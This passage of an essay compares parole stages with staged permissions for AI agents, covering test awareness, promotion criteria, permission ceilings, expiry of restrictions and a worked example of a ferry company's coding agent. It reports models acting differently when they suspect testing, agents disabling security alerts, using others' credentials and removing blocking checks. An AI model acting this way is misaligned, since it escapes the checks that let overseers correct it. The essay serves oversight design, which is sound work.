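A remote prison farm reveals little about how a man will handle money or drink, and an artificial test may reveal as little about how an AI agent will behave in real use. If the next stage involves long jobs on a real project, the current one should too. OpenAI draws a similar lesson from its own incidents, saying that tests are most useful when their tasks are as long and varied as those in real use. It also says that its model behaved more safely in use as it improved on tests built from real failures. This is one company's account of its own model, but it fits the argument for realistic stages.

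AI systems raise a further difficulty. Owen knows when he is on leave and that staff may check on him, but a model has to infer from what it reads whether it is being tested. Many models can do this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were from tests. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

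Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked directly, not whether a model considers unprompted that it might be being tested, or acts on its conclusion. Researchers often look for unprompted suspicion in a model's written reasoning, which can leave some of it out. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for an earlier version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade news site Forkast. Sol may have suspected a test less often, or only written its suspicions down less often.

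*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in similar moments of real programming work. All six did worse in the test, although one might expect models to behave better when they think they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gap as 10 to 37 percentage points.

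The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. Those that correctly guessed it was about heeding warnings succeeded in 61 percent of attempts, while those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material succeeded in only 23 percent. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted trick has a reason to ignore it. In a later experiment by Hsu and Arnesen, telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose improved its results and telling it the wrong one made them worse. The test cases and real cases matched only roughly, so the size of the gap is less certain than the effect of the stated purpose.

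In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's report on the model of that name. Researchers weakened the model's internal signals linked to recognising a test. It then became modestly more willing to go along with misuse and harmful instructions, while most other results barely changed. Perhaps it had been behaving well because it suspected a test. Anthropic also suggests that the model may spot misuse partly by noticing that something is staged, in which case weakening the signals impaired a useful skill.

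A developer therefore cannot correct for models recognising tests by lowering every score. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that this recognition can make misbehaviour look either rarer or more common than it is, and that a test which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. In Hsu and Arnesen's data, a developer who relied on the test alone might have held back models that were doing better in practice, much as a parole panel might keep safe people in prison because they failed a badly designed stage.

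Supervised work on a real project avoids much of this problem because the task isn't staged. The agent may still learn that a person reads everything it does. Staff can gradually withdraw that check, as a prison might with Owen's weekends, by reviewing a random share of the agent's work afterwards without indicating in advance which pieces they will read.

### Criteria for moving up

The parole test of "minimal risk" has no numerical threshold, and prisoners cannot be sure what will satisfy a panel. Developers can set more exact tests for AI agents. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for agents that repair computer networks, in which an agent is promoted only after its scores have stayed above set levels for a minimum period. One score is the share of faults it fixes correctly without human help. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) sets permissions separately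 for each skill, so an agent could send routine letters alone while still needing approval for invoices. Promotion requires evidence and a recorded decision by a person, but demotion is automatic when quality falls.

Written criteria let an outsider check whether a developer kept to its own rules, but they also give people a reason to improve the score instead of the system. Pennsylvania's halfway houses could have raised their scores by removing residents likely to fail. Staff responsible for a network agent could raise the share of faults it fixes alone by giving it easy ones, or by no longer stepping in when they should. A coding agent might write the tests it has to pass.

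Zhang and Zhang therefore object to letting a good record raise the limit on what an agent may ever do. They separate the agent's current permissions from a ceiling that only the user can change. If P is the set of actions that the system proposes to allow and B is the ceiling, the agent gets only the actions in both:

allowed actions = P ∩ B

Suppose an agent has an excellent record, and the system proposes to let it edit code, run tests and release software. If the ceiling covers only reading, editing and testing, the agent may edit and test but may not release software unless a person grants a new permission. This protection depends on choosing the ceiling well, and a very high ceiling provides none.

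Restrictions should also depend on how much damage a task could do. The prison evidence for matching intensity to risk is mixed, since results for low-risk people in Ohio and Iowa conflict. The case for doing so with AI is simpler because it depends on whether a mistake can be undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permission for routine, easily reversed tasks, and permissions that adjust as risks change in areas such as health care. In medicine, *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) would have a system start by monitoring patients and raising alerts, and would allow it limited direct action only after convincing evidence that it is safe.

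### Expiry and review

The Bureau of Prisons did not know how many prisoners could already have moved to a halfway house or home confinement. An AI developer could easily lose track of its restrictions on agents in a similar way, because an agent under an outdated approval rule has no lawyer to challenge the rule and no set date when it ends. One remedy is to have each restriction expire on a set date unless someone justifies it again.

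This is an inference from the prison record. Work on AI permissions often makes the evidence for a wider permission expire instead. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), for example, does not let expired or contradicted evidence count towards promotion. That guards against trusting an agent for too long, but a restriction that has outlived its purpose needs a separate rule.

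Anyone worried about safety will object that a deadline could free a system too early. The tests may run late, or the only person who understands them may leave. A company with a product to sell may be glad to let the deadline pass. A prison sentence forces release on a certain date whether or not the person is ready, and a developer without this problem would be foolish to create it.

A restriction's expiry date can trigger a review instead of a release. The restriction stays in force for perhaps two more weeks while a named person decides whether to lift it. If she renews it, she has to record why, set a new date and describe the evidence that would end it. If she does nothing, the outcome should depend on the stakes. A rule about correcting spelling on a website can lapse, but a rule that stops an agent from deleting customer records should stay, and the missed review should go to her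 manager. Zhang and Zhang's suspension rule is similar in that a change in the agent prompts a review of whether the old permission still fits.

Reviews take time, but usually less than needless restrictions do. Suppose that approving an agent's work takes staff ten hours a week, and a review after 13 weeks takes four hours. Ending the approval requirement at that point would save 390 hours over the rest of the year. On average, the review would save as much staff time as it takes even if the chance of finding the approvals unnecessary were only about one in a hundred.

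A worse danger is that reviewers renew every restriction. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its requests to take a single action, and a busy committee could renew restrictions just as automatically. A developer could have someone outside the team reconsider a random sample of renewals. If that person would have lifted a third of the restrictions, the dates are not prompting real reviews.

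### Breaches, harm and close monitoring

Minnesota's work release program looked worse when researchers counted returns to prison, which can result from rule violations alone, than when they counted new crimes. An AI agent's record should likewise list rule violations separately from any harm it caused.

An AI's breach that does no damage still needs more attention than a prisoner's missed train. Infobae describes an OpenAI agent that turned off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, because it took the instruction to include automatic warnings. Even if no harm followed, every copy of that agent might read the instruction the same way, and one might do so during a real attack. OpenAI's audits also found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task or removed checks that blocked their progress. Recording separately whether a breach weakened a safeguard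 would help, since such a breach is a better warning of later harm than a file saved in the wrong folder.

Close monitoring can also make an agent look worse than it is, as it can with halfway-house residents. If reviewers read every supervised change but only a tenth of the changes an agent makes on its own, they will record far more bad changes under supervision even if the quality is the same. Someone comparing a supervised agent with an unsupervised one might then conclude that the supervised agent is dangerous and keep it under supervision. The network-repair design is open to this mistake because frequent overrides by human colleagues trigger a review and possible demotion, and people override more when they look more closely.

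Dividing by the number of changes that reviewers actually read removes most of the false difference. Developers' staff can also apply the same check to stored logs from both stages, which halfway houses can't do because nobody can breath-test a parolee for a past evening.

### Mistakes that would carry over

Cohen feared that new programmes would draw in people whom courts would once have left alone. Similarly, a company might build an approval stage for an agent that handles payments, then send its harmless agents through as well because the stage exists and nobody wants to be responsible for skipping it. Before adding a stage, the company should record what each agent would otherwise have been free to do. Knowing that a probationer would otherwise have lived at home might be enough to show that a programme drew them in needlessly, but an agent's old permission may have been careless. The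 company therefore also has to test whether the stage catches anything, which it can do by letting a random share of low-risk tasks bypass it.

Iowa prisoners who took courses were more likely to end up under a halfway house's rules, and an AI agent's promotion could similarly bring more restrictions. Suppose an agent that reads files freely earns the right to edit them, but must now get approval for every file it opens. It can do one new thing but does everything else more slowly. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* requires evidence for any change that allows even one consequential request that was not possible before. That is a sensible trigger for a safety check, but it would apply here even though the agent has less freedom overall, so the developer should also list what the agent can no longer do. Extra restrictions are sometimes right. A model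 that has become very good at hacking needs tighter control, and its developer should give that reason instead of calling the change a promotion.

Alabama's work release is harder to apply to AI. The state profits from prisoners it trusts to work outside, then refuses most of them parole. A developer can also profit for years from an agent that it never stops supervising, but it is not clear that this wrongs the agent, and most companies would gain more by dropping the supervision. The lesson that still applies is to be honest about the purpose of the stage. If the company calls it a trial, someone must be collecting evidence that could justify ending it. If the work is too dangerous ever to go without approval, the company should call the limit permanent, so that staff do not spend years approving routine changes in the belief that they are testing the agent.

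After William Horton's crimes, Massachusetts ended furloughs for everyone convicted of first-degree murder, although one man's failure was weak evidence about the others. One AI agent's failure can be much stronger evidence about its copies. If one copy escapes its limits, every copy of that version probably has the same weakness, so it is sensible to suspend them all at once. This does not justify suspending every AI system at that stage. The developer should ask what caused the failure. If the cause was a saved instruction that only some copies have, the others can continue. If it was a badly configured network, different models on that network are also at risk. As with temporary release, each suspension should have a review date.

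### An agent in a software project

Suppose a ferry company wants an agent to help maintain its booking website. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended, each with its own evidence. The company has a small team and uses three of them. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Read-only access | Supervised changes | Independent changes |
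|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Read code and logs, but no passwords or customer data; propose fixes in writing | Edit a separate copy of the code and run tests; a programmer approves each change | Release low-risk changes alone; never touch payments, logins or its own permissions |
| Entry test | Staff use the agent's account to try to change files, reach the internet and find passwords, and cannot | Programmers would accept 45 of 50 fixes for bugs they chose, and none of the 50 would do serious damage | 300 changes of one type without a serious fault that automatic tests missed; staff can undo a release within minutes |
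| Time limit | Two weeks, then review | 60 days, then review for each type of change | Permission ends after 90 days, or with a new model or tool, unless staff renew it; they review the remaining limits on the same dates |
| Response to a breach | Opens the wrong folder: correct its access. Tries to get round a block: suspend all copies | Edits outside the task: undo and record it. Hides a change or disables a check: all copies return to read-only | Undo the release; all copies need approval for that type of change until staff find the cause |
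| Evidence that the stage was unnecessary | Agents that skip it at random have no more changes rejected at the next stage | Several versions in turn make no serious fault that automatic tests miss, from the first week | The same checks find as many serious faults in the programmers' own changes |

The entry test for read-only access examines the company's own system and not the agent, to avoid the mistake behind the break-ins of 2026.

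The agent makes about 40 changes a week to the timetable pages, so it can reach 300 within the 60 days. If 1 percent of its changes had serious faults, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of making 300 without one. After 300 changes without a serious fault, the company can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 percent, provided that later changes resemble these. A 1 percent rate would still mean a serious fault about every two and a half weeks, which is acceptable on a timetable page if someone can fix it in minutes.

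The company could not accept that rate for payments. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, it would need 3,000 faultless changes, which would take about 75 weeks at the same pace. A 60-day trial is too short to show this, so the company permanently requires approval for payment changes and does not pretend that the agent is working towards the removal of that requirement.

When the agent starts making changes independently, the company runs only one copy at first. If 50 copies worked at the same pace, a 1 percent fault rate would produce 20 serious faults a week, more than the staff could undo quickly.

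In the fifth month the developer replaces the underlying model. *Soei* would automatically demote an agent if its errors rose past a set limit when it repeated old tasks after such an upgrade. The ferry company reruns 200 old tasks and finds no increase. But the new model might recognise last spring's timetable as a test, so a programmer must also approve the agent's next 100 real changes. If those go well, the new version can work independently again without repeating the whole 60 days.

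Two months later a programmer asks the agent to stop error messages from waking him at night. It turns off the alert for failed payments, and a colleague notices within an hour. No customer has lost money, so the company records a breach without harm, but it also notes that the agent weakened a safeguard. Every copy of the agent could make the same mistake, so the company requires approval for all changes to alerts and sets a review for two weeks later. The agent still corrects the timetable pages without approval.
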